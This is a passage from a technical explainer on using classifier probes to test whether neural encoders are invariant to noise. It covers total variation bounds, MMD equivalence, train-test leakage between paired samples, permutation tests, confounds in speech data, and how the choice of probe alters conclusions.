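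A single accuracy also doesn't show whether noise changes every code slightly or a few drastically. A best accuracy of 60% could mean that noise shifts all the codes by half a standard deviation in the same direction, or that it leaves 80% of them unchanged and alters the other 20% so much that they are always recognizable as noisy.

When the marked share is very small, accuracy stays close to 50%. Michel and Näf drew two sets of 12-dimensional points from the same Gaussian cloud, except that 1% of the second set came from another cloud, 3σ away in two of the coordinates. The TV is just under 0.01, so no classifier can exceed 50.5%. They trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and it scored 49.9% on 20,000 points. They then raised the estimated probability it needed to answer "second set" from 0.5 to 0.7. It gave that answer for 75 points of the second set and only 13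 of the first, which is strong evidence of a difference, although the accuracy rose only to 50.3%. A noise that ruined one image in a hundred could be just as hard to detect from a probe's accuracy.

The probe's individual outputs can help show how the two sets differ. Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest examining the samples that the classifier labels most confidently. Lu and colleagues average the classifier's estimated probability over each code's nearest neighbours and treat neighbourhoods where the average is far from one half as places where the two sets differ.

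### What encoding does to the score

An encoder cannot make clean and noisy inputs more distinguishable than they already are. Let f be the encoder and h any probe that reads its codes. Running f and then h amounts to a classifier that reads the original image, with exactly the same accuracy. Whatever accuracy is possible on the codes is therefore also possible on the images, and

TV between codes ≤ TV between inputs

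This is the *data-processing inequality* for total variation distance. It also holds from one layer to the next, so the best possible accuracy cannot rise as the signal passes through a network.

When 20% of the pixels in MNIST images are zeroed, the best possible classifier could probably tell clean from noisy images with close to 100% accuracy using the raw pixels, because clean digits rarely have isolated black pixels in the middle of a stroke. If so, the much lower scores on the 2014 codes would reflect both information the encoders discarded and information the SVM failed to use, in unknown proportions.

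The inequality applies to the best possible classifier, but a particular kind of classifier may well do better after encoding. Suppose the input is a single number, which is 0 when clean and either −1 or 1, equally often, when noisy. A linear classifier on one number can only set a threshold. The best it can do is 75%, for example with a threshold at 0.5, which labels every clean input and half of the noisy ones correctly. If the encoder squares the number, all noisy inputs become 1, and a linear classifier can label every input correctly. The encoder has added no information, but it has put the existing information in a form that a threshold can use.

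This can happen only if the encoder is non-linear. A weighted sum of weighted sums of the inputs is also a weighted sum of the inputs, so any linear probe on linear codes is equivalent to a linear probe on the inputs. As expected, Ben-David and colleagues report that a random linear projection made financial and biomedical text much harder for a linear classifier to separate. With about 3 million yes-or-no features for each word, the proxy A-distance was 1.796, which corresponds to 95% accuracy. After the projection reduced these features to 200 numbers, the distance was 0.223, or 56% accuracy.

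Ganin and colleagues show the opposite effect with a non-linear encoder. They measured how well a linear SVM could tell Amazon reviews of one product category from those of another. The encoder took 5,000 word features per review and was a stack of five denoising layers, trained with a corruption probability of 50%. The proxy A-distance was larger for its codes than for the raw features, as earlier researchers had also found. The codes combined the output of all five layers with the original features, 30,000 numbers in total. Because they contained the complete input, their TV was exactly that of the raw data, so the whole increase came from making the difference easier for a linear classifier to find.

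The same distinction matters for the speech recogniser Whisper, where probes scored much higher on late layers than on layer 0. Later layers cannot add evidence of noise that was absent from earlier ones, so a classifier given the full set of layer-0 vectors could, in principle, have done at least as well. The probe received only the average of those vectors over time, which discards a lot of information, and the later layers apparently put the evidence into a form that averaging preserves.

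### The classifier test as an MMD

Probe accuracy and the MMD look like different kinds of measurement, one based on a trained classifier and the other on a formula. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, prove that a classifier test is equivalent to an MMD test with a particular kernel. Let f(z) be the score that a trained classifier gives to a code z, with a positive score meaning "clean". The kernel is

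k(z, z′) = ¼ if f(z) and f(z′) are both positive, and 0 otherwise

This kernel corresponds to a single feature, which is ½ for codes that the classifier calls clean and 0 for all others. Its average is ½ P(f > 0) over the clean codes and ½ Q(f > 0) over the noisy ones. The distance between the two averages is

½ |P(f > 0) − Q(f > 0)| = |accuracy − ½|

by the formula for accuracy at the start of this section. Liu and colleagues define the MMD as this distance, whereas Li and colleagues square it. In the unsquared form, the 61.1% of the 2014 MMD autoencoder is an MMD of 0.111, and the 82.5% of the denoising one is 0.325.

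In practice, the two tests differ in how they choose their kernels. Li and colleagues' training penalty used a Gaussian kernel that depended only on the distance between two codes. Once the encoder was frozen, their SVM defined a second kernel, fitted to whatever differences remained. The MMD autoencoder had therefore learned to reduce a different MMD from the one the experimenters measured.

The classifier's kernel is much cruder than the Gaussian one because it reduces each code to a yes or a no. A zero MMD means only that the two sets have equal shares of codes on the "clean" side of one boundary, and a chance score has the same weakness. The kernel also ignores confidence, so a code far from the boundary counts no more than one right beside it. Liu and colleagues point out that this makes the result much noisier. The kernel f(z) f(z′) avoids this problem by using the classifier's score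 itself, and its MMD is the difference between the average scores of the two sets.

A Gaussian kernel has the opposite weakness. In theory its MMD is zero only for identical distributions, but with limited data it can miss differences that a fitted kernel would find. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with two sets of points in the plane, each with nine clusters in the same locations. The clusters are round in one set and stretched in the other, each in a different way. A Gaussian kernel is the same in every direction and location, so it needs many samples to separate the two sets. A kernel built on a trained neural network can adapt to the shape of each cluster, and in their experiments it detected the difference with far fewer samples.

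## Building the test set and judging the score

The link between probe accuracy and total variation distance holds only if the test codes are independent of the codes the probe trained on. The usual way of making the data breaks this condition because each noisy image is a copy of a clean one, so the codes come in pairs. Splitting the data carelessly can then push the score far from its correct value.

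### Twins on opposite sides of the split

Suppose an encoder gives every image and its noisy copy the same code, and gives different images different codes. The probe is a one-nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each test code the label of the closest training code. The experimenter randomly puts 80% of all the codes in the training set and 20% in the test set.

For any test code, there is a probability of 0.8 that its twin is in the training set. The twin lies at distance zero and has the opposite label, so the probe is wrong. With probability 0.2 the twin is in the test set too. The nearest training code then belongs to another image, and its label is right half of the time. The expected accuracy is

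0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%

although the encoder is perfectly invariant and the score should be 50%.

An experimenter who saw a score of 10% would at least know something was wrong. The leak does more harm when it offsets a real difference between clean and noisy codes. Suppose one unit of the code is 0 for every clean image and 0.01 for every noisy one, while the other units vary much more from image to image. A threshold on that unit would label every code correctly. But the twin is still the nearest neighbour, so the one-nearest-neighbour probe cannot score above 20%. A probe that partly memorises its training codes and partly finds the real difference could score near 50%, which would make the encoder look invariant.

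Splitting the data by image rather than by code fixes this, because an image's clean and noisy codes then both go into the training set or both into the test set. If the two codes are identical, any probe then assigns them the same label and gets exactly one right, so it scores exactly 50%. If Li and colleagues split individual codes at random and their SVM was flexible enough to memorise, the leak lowered their scores, probably most for the encoder that kept each image's two codes closest together.

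Such leaks occur in established benchmarks. Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026), in *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, audited the UCR archive, a standard collection of 128 datasets for classifying time series, and found 17 in which at least one test series is identical to a training series. If the copies have the same label, the score rises. In a dataset called Crop, a classifier correctly classified 99.2% of the repeated series and 72.2% of the rest. In ElectricDevices, where some copies have conflicting labels, as clean and noisy twins always do, it correctly classified only 36.5% of the repeated series and 75.2% of the rest.

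If the clean and noisy sets contain different recordings, as they did in the Whisper experiment, leakage can instead raise a noise probe's score, even for an encoder that ignores noise. When an experimenter cuts each recording into pieces and splits the pieces at random between the training and test sets, the probe can learn which voices or rooms go with each label and use them to classify the test pieces. All pieces of a recording, and preferably all recordings of a speaker, have to go in the same set.

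Even when pairs are kept intact, the score can mislead if another factor is balanced only across the full dataset. *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from brain imaging. An experiment has four runs, each with one trial of condition A and one of condition B, in the order AB in two runs and BA in the other two. The measurement is 10 for the first trial in a run and 20 for the second, regardless of condition. If the test set is one AB run, the training set has one AB run and two BA runs, so A is mostly 20 and B mostly 10. The classifier learns that high values mean A and gets both test trials wrong. The same happens whichever run is tested, so the accuracy is 0%. Testing on one AB run and one BA run together gives exactly 50%.

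### The null distribution

How far above 50% does a score have to be before it counts as evidence? Lopez-Paz and Oquab answer this for independent test codes. If the two distributions are identical, every answer of the probe is a coin toss, and its accuracy on n test codes approximately follows the normal distribution

N(1/2, 1/(4n))

with a standard error of 1/(2√n). For n = 2,000 the standard error is 1.1 percentage points, and an accuracy above 51.8% would occur by chance only 5% of the time. With 100 test codes the standard error is 5 points and the threshold is 58.2%.

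A better probe does not remove this uncertainty. *Cross-validation failure* (2017) reports an experiment with a classifier that was built from full knowledge of how the data arose and needed no training. Its measured accuracies varied about as much as those of a trained classifier, so the spread came from the small test sets. The standard error also applies only to one trained probe on one frozen encoder. It does not measure how much the score would change if someone retrained the encoder from a different random start.

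Lopez-Paz and Oquab also derive the test's power, the probability that it detects a real difference. If the probe's true accuracy is ½ + ε and the experimenter accepts a false-alarm rate α, the power is approximately

Φ( (ε√n − ½ Φ⁻¹(1 − α)) / √(¼ − ε²) )

With α = 5%, a true accuracy of 52% and 2,000 test codes, the power is only 56%. With 8,000 it is 97%.

The power depends mainly on ε√n, and using more codes for training can raise ε but leaves fewer for testing, which lowers n. With 10,000 codes, for example, training on 8,000 might give a probe with a true accuracy of 53%, and training on 5,000 one with 52.5%. The weaker probe has 5,000 test codes instead of 2,000, which raises the power from 85% to 97%. It is therefore better for detecting a difference, although the stronger probe would give a higher minimum for the total variation distance.

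Some tests train and evaluate on the same data. Grosso, Letizia and colleagues (2024), in *Goodness of fit by Neyman-Pearson testing*, compared methods for finding unexpected patterns in particle-physics data, and their test was more sensitive when it used all the data for both steps. To account for overfitting, they compare the result with the values that the same procedure produces when there is no difference. A noise probe's accuracy on its own training codes would need the same comparison, and would not give a valid lower bound on the total variation distance.

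### Swapping labels within pairs

Keeping twins together in the test set prevents the leak but makes the test codes dependent, so the formula 1/(2√n), which assumes independence, no longer applies. In *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity*, Stolte, Kappenberg and colleagues (2023) reviewed 118 ways of comparing datasets and also assumed independent samples for most of them.

The correct error bar for pairs is easy to derive. If the probe gives both twins the same answer, it is right about exactly one, so the pair adds no uncertainty. If it gives them different answers, it is right about both or wrong about both, and when the two distributions are identical each outcome has probability ½. With m such pairs among n test codes, the standard error is

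√m / n

For independent codes, m would be about n/4, which gives 1/(2√n) again. But an encoder that keeps twins close together makes m much smaller. Suppose that, out of 1,000 pairs, the probe gives the same answer to both twins in 900, is right about both in 62, and is wrong about both in 38. Its accuracy is 1,024 out of 2,000, or 51.2%, which is barely more than one standard error above chance by the formula for independent codes. The paired comparison is 62 against 38, and a fair coin gives 62 or more heads in 100 tosses only about 1% of the time.

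The independent formula can also understate the standard error. With the one-bit code that noise always flips, the probe gives different answers for the two members of every pair, so m is 1,000 and the standard error is 1.6 points instead of 1.1. The 51.8% threshold would then give a false alarm about 12% of the time instead of 5%.

A *permutation test* accounts for the pairing without a formula. The experimenter swaps the two labels within each pair with probability ½, recomputes the accuracy, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. The p-value is the share of repeats in which the accuracy is at least as high as with the real labels. *Exact Comparison of Explanatory Strength of Two Dependent Predictors* (2026) uses such swaps because they preserve the correlation within each pair, which shuffling all the values together would destroy. *Exact Paired-Permutation Testing for Structured Test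 Statistics* (2022) applies the same idea to language-processing systems, where the null hypothesis is that the results are independent of which system produced them.

*Discriminative Calibration* (Yao and Domke, 2023) uses a classifier to check whether statistical software draws samples from the right distribution. Each simulation produces a batch of related examples. Yao and Domke keep each batch entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set, and they shuffle labels only within batches. A noise probe needs both precautions.

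The experimenter also has to choose whether to retrain the probe after each shuffle. Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, point out that shuffling only the test labels checks whether one particular classifier beats chance, while retraining checks whether the whole procedure can learn one that does. They prefer retraining but give no formal analysis. Retraining needs more care when codes are paired, because it requires a stronger condition than distributional invariance. With a fixed probe, the swap test requires only that clean and noisy codes have the same distribution. With retraining, the test is guaranteed to be exact only if exchanging the two codes of a pair would also leave their joint distribution unchanged.

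A simpler design uses each image only once, with a random half of the images clean and the other half noisy. All the codes are then independent, so the standard formula applies. However, this design produces half as many codes and loses the extra sensitivity that pairing can provide.

### When accuracy is the wrong statistic

Accuracy ignores the probe's confidence, so it discards some of the information in the data. Kim, Ramdas and colleagues (2021), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two-Sample Testing*, calculated the loss for two Gaussian clouds with different centres and the same shape. A test based on a linear classifier's accuracy has an efficiency of 1/√π, or 0.564, relative to the best test for that problem, so it needs roughly 1.8 times as much data for the same power. They also prove that, for any classifier in any number of dimensions, the power approaches 100% as the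 data grow if the classifier's true accuracy stays a fixed amount above chance.

Kim and colleagues recommend a specialised test when the researcher can specify the expected difference, and classification accuracy when the data are plentiful and structured but the difference is hard to specify. A noise probe is usually the second case. Unlike a p-value, the probe's accuracy also measures the size of the difference.

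*Conformal C2ST* (Bansal, Chen and Scott, 2026) keeps the classifier but replaces its accuracy with ranks. For a noise probe, the method would rank the probe's score for a noisy code among its scores for, say, 99 clean codes. If the clean and noisy distributions are identical, all 100 ranks are equally likely, so if noisy codes keep ranking near one end, the distributions differ. This works even when the probe's threshold is badly off. For example, a probe that labels every code "clean" has an accuracy of exactly 50%, but it may still give noisy codes lower scores.

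Bansal and colleagues tested this on simulated telescope images, comparing samples from a correct procedure with samples from a biased one. At a moderate bias, the ordinary accuracy test detected the difference in 28% of 50 trials, and two conformal versions detected it in 50% and 66%. At full bias, but with a classifier damaged by mixing its weights with random ones, the rates were 40%, 74% and 86%. When the classifier was almost random, all three tests mostly failed. The conformal versions also did best at separating clean photographs from blurred, swirled or noisy ones, though this experiment compared images rather than a frozen encoder's codes.

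One of the two versions has an exact false-alarm rate for any classifier and any sample size, but it needs a fresh set of clean samples for every test point. Both versions assume that the test and comparison samples are interchangeable when there is no difference. For a noise probe, this means comparing a noisy code with the clean codes of *other* images, not with the clean code of the same image.

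### Differences that come with the noise

A significant score shows that the two sets of codes differ, but the cause may not be noise. If the noisy recordings contain more angry speech than the clean ones, the probe can tell the two sets apart by detecting anger.

In *Multiclass Speech Classification Under Noise Disparity*, Amiri, Biswas and colleagues (2026) deliberately created an extreme case. They took 5,531 recordings of angry, neutral, sad and happy speech and gave each emotion its own background noise (a kitchen, a park, a meeting or a cafeteria). They then trained a small classifier to recognise the emotion from the codes of wav2vec 2.0, a widely used speech encoder. Guessing gives 25%, and a classifier trained and tested on clean speech reached 59.3%.

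| Noise in the training data | Accuracy with the same noise | Accuracy on clean speech |
|---|---|---|
| Speech 100 times as powerful as noise (20 dB) | 82.5% | 44.2% |
| Speech 10 times as powerful (10 dB) | 94.4% | 28.2% |
| Random level between the two | 88.6% | 38.3% |

The classifier had learned to recognise the noise, and after training with the louder noise it did hardly better than guessing on clean speech. Conversely, a noise probe can score well by recognising emotion. Each emotion in these data is paired with its own noise type, so the probe could score about 59% on codes that carried information only about emotion.

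Removing the noise first did not help. Amiri and colleagues cleaned the recordings with speech-enhancement software, and a classifier trained on the cleaned recordings scored up to 85.4% on similarly cleaned test data. This is well above the 59.3% possible from clean speech, so the software had left traces that depended on the original noise. Adding the noises of all the other emotions to every recording did work. With the exact noise signals, accuracy at 20 dB was 53.3% on noisy speech and 52.3% on clean speech. With noise estimated from pauses in the speech, a gap of 12 points remained at 10 dB.

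Confounds can also arise in ordinary data without anyone adding them. In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) used five collections of clinical speech to train some classifiers on the full recordings and others on only the parts without speech. No speaker appeared in both the training and test sets. The table gives their results with wav2vec 2.0 codes as weighted F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms for each class.

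| Collection | What the classifier predicts | Full recording | Silence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria (impaired articulation) | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| UCLASS | Recording site | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Neurovoz | Parkinson's disease | 0.75 | 0.65 |

In three of the five, silence was at least as informative as speech. The UCLASS result is the most relevant to noise probes because it shows that codes can reveal the recording site. If clean recordings come from one site and noisy ones from another, a probe can score highly by identifying the site.

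TORGO has only 15 speakers, so a test set of 20% contains about three, and small differences in score mean little. In DAIC-WOZ, 76% of the participants are not depressed, so always answering "not depressed" would give a weighted F1 of about 0.66, only slightly below the 0.74.

Loudness was an obvious possible confound in TORGO because features related to it had the most influence on a classifier that used 88 standard acoustic measurements. Jouaiti and Ma equalised the loudness of the recordings, but the score on silence went from 0.90 to 0.92. Removing one suspected confound may therefore leave others that allow an equally high score.

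Making noisy copies of the same clean recordings avoids differences in speaker, site and content, but it can introduce differences in processing. For instance, adding noise as powerful as the speech doubles the total power, so a probe may respond to loudness alone. Saving only the noisy copies in a compressed format would add another clue. The clean files should go through the same steps as the noisy ones, with the noise set to zero.

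Görgen and colleagues suggest running the same analysis on variables that should not matter. For a noise probe, this means training it on loudness or clip length instead of the codes, with the same split. A score of 70% from loudness alone would be a warning. Another check is to label half of the clean codes "noisy" at random, which should give about 50%. Using the same analysis matters because a different kind can miss the problem. In their four-run example, a standard t-test on reaction times found nothing, while the cross-validated classifier again scored 0%.

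They also found a less obvious confound in real brain scans. The estimates for one type of button press averaged 12 trials, while those for the other averaged only 3 and so varied more. A linear SVM seemed to find information about the button across much of the brain within two seconds of the press, before blood flow could have responded. Speech codes averaged over time could have the same problem if the noisy clips are shorter than the clean ones.

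Researchers who cannot match the two sets on a confound can correct for it by weighting the recordings, but only if they have measured it. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) describes a reweighted accuracy that equals 50% for any classifier if the two sets differ only in the distribution of the confound. Suppose 60% of the clean recordings are loud but only 20% of the noisy ones are. Each loud noisy recording then counts 60/20 = 3 times, and each quiet noisy recording counts 40/80 = 0.5 times. The method cannot correct for loudness if loud recordings occur only in the clean set.

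### Baselines, noise levels and unfamiliar noise

A noise probe's score on the codes needs to be compared with a baseline score on the raw inputs, using the same images and the same split. The 2014 paper lacked this baseline. Without it, a score of 52% on the codes could mean that the encoder removed or hid the trace of the noise, or that the noise was already hard to detect in the raw inputs.

The score also depends on the noise level. With weak enough noise, every encoder scores near 50%. In the Gaussian case, if the shift in the codes grows in proportion to the noise, a classifier that reaches 52% accuracy at one noise level reaches 60% at five times that level and 84% at twenty times. A single score therefore describes an encoder only at the noise level tested. The ranking of two encoders may also change as the noise grows, which would be visible only if both were scored at several levels.

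Testing with unfamiliar noise shows how far the result extends. The 2014 MMD autoencoder was trained on zeroed pixels, and the SVM test used zeroed pixels too, so its low score is not evidence of invariance to blur. Amiri and colleagues found that such training can have a narrow effect. They added a noise from one randomly chosen other emotion to each recording and changed it in every round of training, but accuracy at 20 dB was still 74.3% with the original noise and 47.9% on clean speech. They suggest that the classifier learned to ignore the changing noise and kept using the noise that stayed fixed.

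An experimenter can also test the probe on a kind of noise it was not trained on, for example by training it to detect zeroed pixels and then testing it on blurred images. A high score would mean that the two kinds of noise change the codes in a similar way. A score near 50% would mean only that this probe does not transfer to blurred images.

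## How the choice of classifier changes the result

Two probes can produce very different scores on the same codes, even with a well-built test set. In the speech experiment by Ritter-Gutierrez and colleagues, one model scored 27.07% with one probe and 55.02% with another. Guessing gives 25%, so only the first score suggests near-perfect invariance. Changing the probe also changed the ranking of the models, and therefore the conclusion about which part of their training suppressed the noise.

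### Two probes, two rankings

The models in this experiment come from distillation, which trains a small network (the student) to reproduce the codes of a large one (the teacher). The teacher is HuBERT, a speech encoder with 95 million parameters, and the students have 23 million. An earlier method for making such students robust to noise, also by Ritter-Gutierrez and colleagues, added two terms to the training loss. The *cross-correlation* term pushes each dimension of the student's code to correlate with the same dimension of the teacher's code and with no other. The *self-correlation* term penalises correlations between dimensions of the student's own code. The earlier paper attributed the robustness to the self-correlation term but never tested the two terms separately, so Ritter-Gutierrez and colleagues trained one student with both terms and another without the self-correlation term.

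They then measured both with two probes. The first, copied from the earlier method's released code, averages the representation over time, reduces its 768 numbers to 32 by principal component analysis (PCA), and trains a random forest on the result. The second trains logistic regression, a linear classifier, on all 768 numbers.

| Training of the student | 32 components, random forest | 768 dimensions, logistic regression |
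|---|---|---|
| Plain distillation, clean speech | 95.76% | 96.88% |
| Plain distillation, noisy speech | 31.03% | 76.98% |
| Cross-correlation term only, noisy speech | 27.07% | 55.02% |
| Both terms, noisy speech | 33.73% | 55.55% |

With a random forest as the classifier, adding the self-correlation term appears to make the noise easier to identify, and plain distillation on noisy speech scores as slightly more invariant than the full method. With logistic regression, the term appears to make almost no difference, and plain distillation scores more than 20 points worse than either of the other two.

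The two probes rank the models differently because the first probe scores some models too low by much more than others. The gap between the probes is 1 point for the model trained on clean speech, 46 points for plain distillation on noisy speech, 28 for the cross-correlation model and 22 for the full method.

### How the reduction hides noise

PCA finds the direction in which the codes vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. Keeping 32 components means keeping the first 32 of these directions. PCA does not use the noise labels, so these may not be the directions in which clean and noisy codes differ.

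A code with two units shows how the noise can disappear. Let s be some property of the speech, such as the pitch of the voice, that varies between recordings with a standard deviation of 10. Both units track s, and two types of noise, A and B, shift them slightly in opposite directions:

unit 1 = s + 0.1 for type A, s − 0.1 for type B

unit 2 = s − 0.1 for type A, s + 0.1 for type B

1. Both units rise and fall with s, so the direction of greatest variance is their sum.
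2. The shifts cancel in the sum, which is 2s for both types of noise.
3. The difference between the units contains the noise type but accounts for only 0.01% of the variance, so a reduction to one component discards it.
4. A probe that reads the remaining component can only guess, and scores 50%.

Logistic regression on both units can subtract one from the other. The result is 0.2 for type A and −0.2 for type B, so the classifier can be right every time.

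Ritter-Gutierrez and colleagues give the same explanation for their 27.07%. Without the self-correlation term, the student's dimensions stay correlated, and the information about noise lies in low-variance combinations of them that PCA discards. The term removes these correlations and moves the information onto individual dimensions with more variance, so PCA keeps more of it. The random forest's score therefore rises, although the codes contain about as much information about noise as before.

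The two probes also differ in their classifiers, and the paper does not report results for a random forest on all 768 dimensions or logistic regression on the 32 components. Some of the gap may therefore come from the forest. Each split in a decision tree uses only one number, which suits a trace of noise concentrated in a few numbers better than one spread thinly over many.

### Noise that no single dimension reveals

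In the two-unit example, a probe that sees only one unit can reach just 50.4% accuracy, so either unit alone is nearly useless. This is because noise shifts each unit by only 0.1, while its standard deviation is 10. To measure how much information single dimensions carry in the real models, Ritter-Gutierrez and colleagues trained 768 classifiers, one for each dimension, and counted how many exceeded 30% accuracy.

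| Model (noisy speech) | Dimensions above 30% | Best single dimension | All 768 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain distillation | 16 | 31.4% | 77.0% |
| Cross-correlation term only | 5 | 30.5% | 55.0% |
| Both terms | 34 | 35.2% | 55.5% |

The last two models have almost the same joint accuracy, but one has 5 informative dimensions and the other has 34. The self-correlation term therefore redistributes the noise without removing it. The number of informative dimensions is also a bad substitute for joint accuracy, because plain distillation has fewer of them than the full method even though its noise is much easier to detect.

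A joint score of 55% could still be too low if logistic regression were a poor probe for these codes. A further experiment gives some evidence against this. Normally the teacher and the student hear the same speech with different, independently drawn noise. Write a dimension of the teacher's code as s + n_T and the same dimension of the student's as s + n_S, where s comes from the speech and the other parts from the noise. The correlation between the two is

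Var(s) / ( √(Var(s) + Var(n_S)) × √(Var(s) + Var(n_T)) )

Let Var(s) be 1 and the teacher's noise variance 0.25. The correlation is 0.80 if the student's noise variance is also 0.25, and 0.89 if the student suppresses its noise completely. Training for a high correlation therefore favours a student that suppresses noise. If both networks receive identical noise, the formula no longer applies. A student that reproduces the teacher's noise then reaches a correlation of 1, while one that removes it stays at 0.89.

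When Ritter-Gutierrez and colleagues trained the full method with identical noise, logistic regression scored 95.38%, and 719 of the 768 dimensions exceeded 30%. Noise also lowered the student's accuracy at *intent classification*, the task of identifying what a speaker wants from a spoken command, from 95.12% to 82.22%. After training with independent noise, the drop was only from 96.61% to 94.06%. So logistic regression can find the noise in codes of this size from this kind of network, but the experiment does not rule out a trace of noise in the 55% models that only a non-linear probe would detect.

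### Equal scores, unequal task accuracy

The cross-correlation model and the full method get nearly the same score from the better probe, so comparing them tests how well that score predicts task performance. In noise, the cross-correlation model classifies 90.83% of intents correctly and the full method 94.06%. The table gives the results on four tasks in clean speech and in noise (recordings from CHiME-3, with speech 10 times as powerful as the noise).

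| Task | Plain distillation | Cross-correlation only | Both terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent classification, accuracy | 93.03% → 89.29% | 95.60% → 90.83% | 96.61% → 94.06% |
| Emotion recognition, accuracy | 60.73% → 59.03% | 62.13% → 60.38% | 64.71% → 63.09% |
| Keyword spotting, accuracy | 95.41% → 93.15% | 95.16% → 94.31% | 95.59% → 94.38% |
| Speech recognition, word error rate | 16.98% → 20.47% | 16.40% → 20.83% | 15.35% → 18.18% |

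After correction for multiple tests, the differences between the last two models were statistically significant in intent classification and emotion recognition but not in keyword spotting or speech recognition.

Ritter-Gutierrez and colleagues conclude that the self-correlation term makes the codes better for tasks in general, perhaps because a linear task head benefits from less redundant inputs. The gains on clean speech support this. On intent classification, though, the term raises accuracy by 1.0 point in clean speech and 3.2 points in noise, so it also cuts the accuracy lost to noise from 4.8 points to 2.6. Plain distillation loses 3.7 points, less than the cross-correlation model's 4.8, although noise is far easier to identify from its representations. The significance tests compared accuracies, not these losses, so the losses are weaker evidence.

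The mismatch between the probe's score and the task results remains when the probe's score, which covers four types of noise, is limited to CHiME-3, the only noise in the task test. Logistic regression recognised CHiME-3 noise in 58.4% of cases for the cross-correlation model and in 65.9% for the full method, yet the full method was more accurate on the task.

### Weak probes and strong probes

A weak classifier can miss a real difference completely. In *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models*, Bischoff, Darcher and colleagues (2024) fitted a single Gaussian to data drawn from a mixture of several Gaussians, then compared the mixture with the fitted Gaussian. Both densities have formulas, so they could calculate the best possible accuracy, 65%. A neural network trained on too few samples scored 50%, which is chance level, and one with too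 few hidden units scored about the same. Bischoff and colleagues point out that researchers who want a low score can get one by putting little effort into the classifier.

Most researchers who study probes have the opposite worry, that a powerful probe scores well through its own learning and reveals little about the code. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the codes of ELMo, a language model. For comparison, they created a *control task* in which each distinct word is randomly assigned one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and keeps it in every sentence. These tags follow no grammatical rule, so a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's tag. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

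| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network is only 0.1 points better than the linear probe on the real tags but much better at memorising. Hewitt and Liang therefore recommend selective probes, whose accuracy depends more on what the representation encodes.

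Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject this advice. They argue that a probe should estimate the mutual information between code and label, which is how much knowing the code reduces uncertainty about the label. Any probe gives a lower bound on this quantity, and a better probe gives a tighter one, so they recommend always using the most accurate probe available. They see no difference between a probe learning the task and a code containing the answer, because a probe cannot predict the label from information the code lacks.

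Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a definition that accommodates both sides. An encrypted message has high mutual information with its contents, but a reader without the key can learn nothing from it. They therefore define information relative to a family V of permitted predictors. Let H_V(Y) be the lowest average log loss that any predictor in V can reach on the label Y without seeing the code, and H_V(Y | Z) the lowest it can reach when it sees the code Z. The *usable information*, or V-information, is

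I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Z)

With equal numbers of clean and noisy codes, usable information ranges from 0 to 1 bit. In the earlier example, where noisy codes form a shell around the clean ones, it is 0 for logistic regression if the shell is even, but it can approach 1 bit for a classifier family with curved boundaries. If the family V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. A linear probe and a large network therefore estimate different quantities, and a researcher may have good reason to want either.

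### Which remedies suit a noise probe

Control tasks are of little use for the standard noise probe. They work for words because the same words occur in the training and test data. Hewitt and Liang note that accuracy on a control task cannot exceed the share of test words that also occur in training, plus lucky guesses on the rest. The equivalent for noise would give each image a random label, shared by its clean and noisy codes. If the experimenter splits the data by image, no test image occurs in training, so memorising does not help and control accuracy is about 50%. Selectivity is then just the probe's accuracy minus chance. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports a similar result for networks that process sequences of symbols. With labels shuffled between whole sequences, control accuracy on a two-way task stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes reached almost 100%.

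*Probing Classifiers* makes the related point that it is unclear how to extend control tasks beyond properties of single words. Control tasks become useful again when the same items appear in both the training and test data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies probes that could exploit a state's position in a chain of reasoning. One control gives each position a random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Noise experiments often use the same few background recordings in both the training and test data. Giving each background recording a random noise-type label would show how well the probe can memorise individual recordings.

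Selectivity protects researchers from overrating a high score, but a claim of invariance is at risk when the score is too low. Choosing a small, selective probe makes that error more likely. Hewitt and Liang could shrink their network with almost no loss of accuracy because parts of speech are easy to read from ELMo's representations, but a faint trace of noise may not be.

Pimentel and colleagues' rule of using the best-performing probe fits a claim of invariance better. The highest accuracy also gives the tightest lower bound on the total variation distance between clean and noisy codes. Usable information fits too, provided that the researcher names the family of probes, because the claim that logistic regression finds almost nothing is much narrower than the claim that the code is invariant. For example, Xu and colleagues trained codes to hide a sensitive attribute, such as a person's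 gender, from a classifier based on distances to the training examples. A two-layer neural network could still recover the attribute with an AUC of 0.857, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

*Probing Classifiers* mentions several studies in which complex probes scored higher than simple ones but ranked the representations in the same order. The speech models are a counterexample, so researchers cannot assume that a weak probe will rank representations correctly.

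### Scaling, regularisation and sample size

Even after choosing a type of classifier, the experimenter can move the score a long way with its settings. A linear SVM minimises

½‖w‖² + C × (sum of the violations)

where a code's violation is 0 if it lies on the correct side of the margin, 1 if it lies exactly on the boundary, and more if it is on the wrong side. The first part is the regularisation, which keeps the weights small, and a smaller C makes it stronger.

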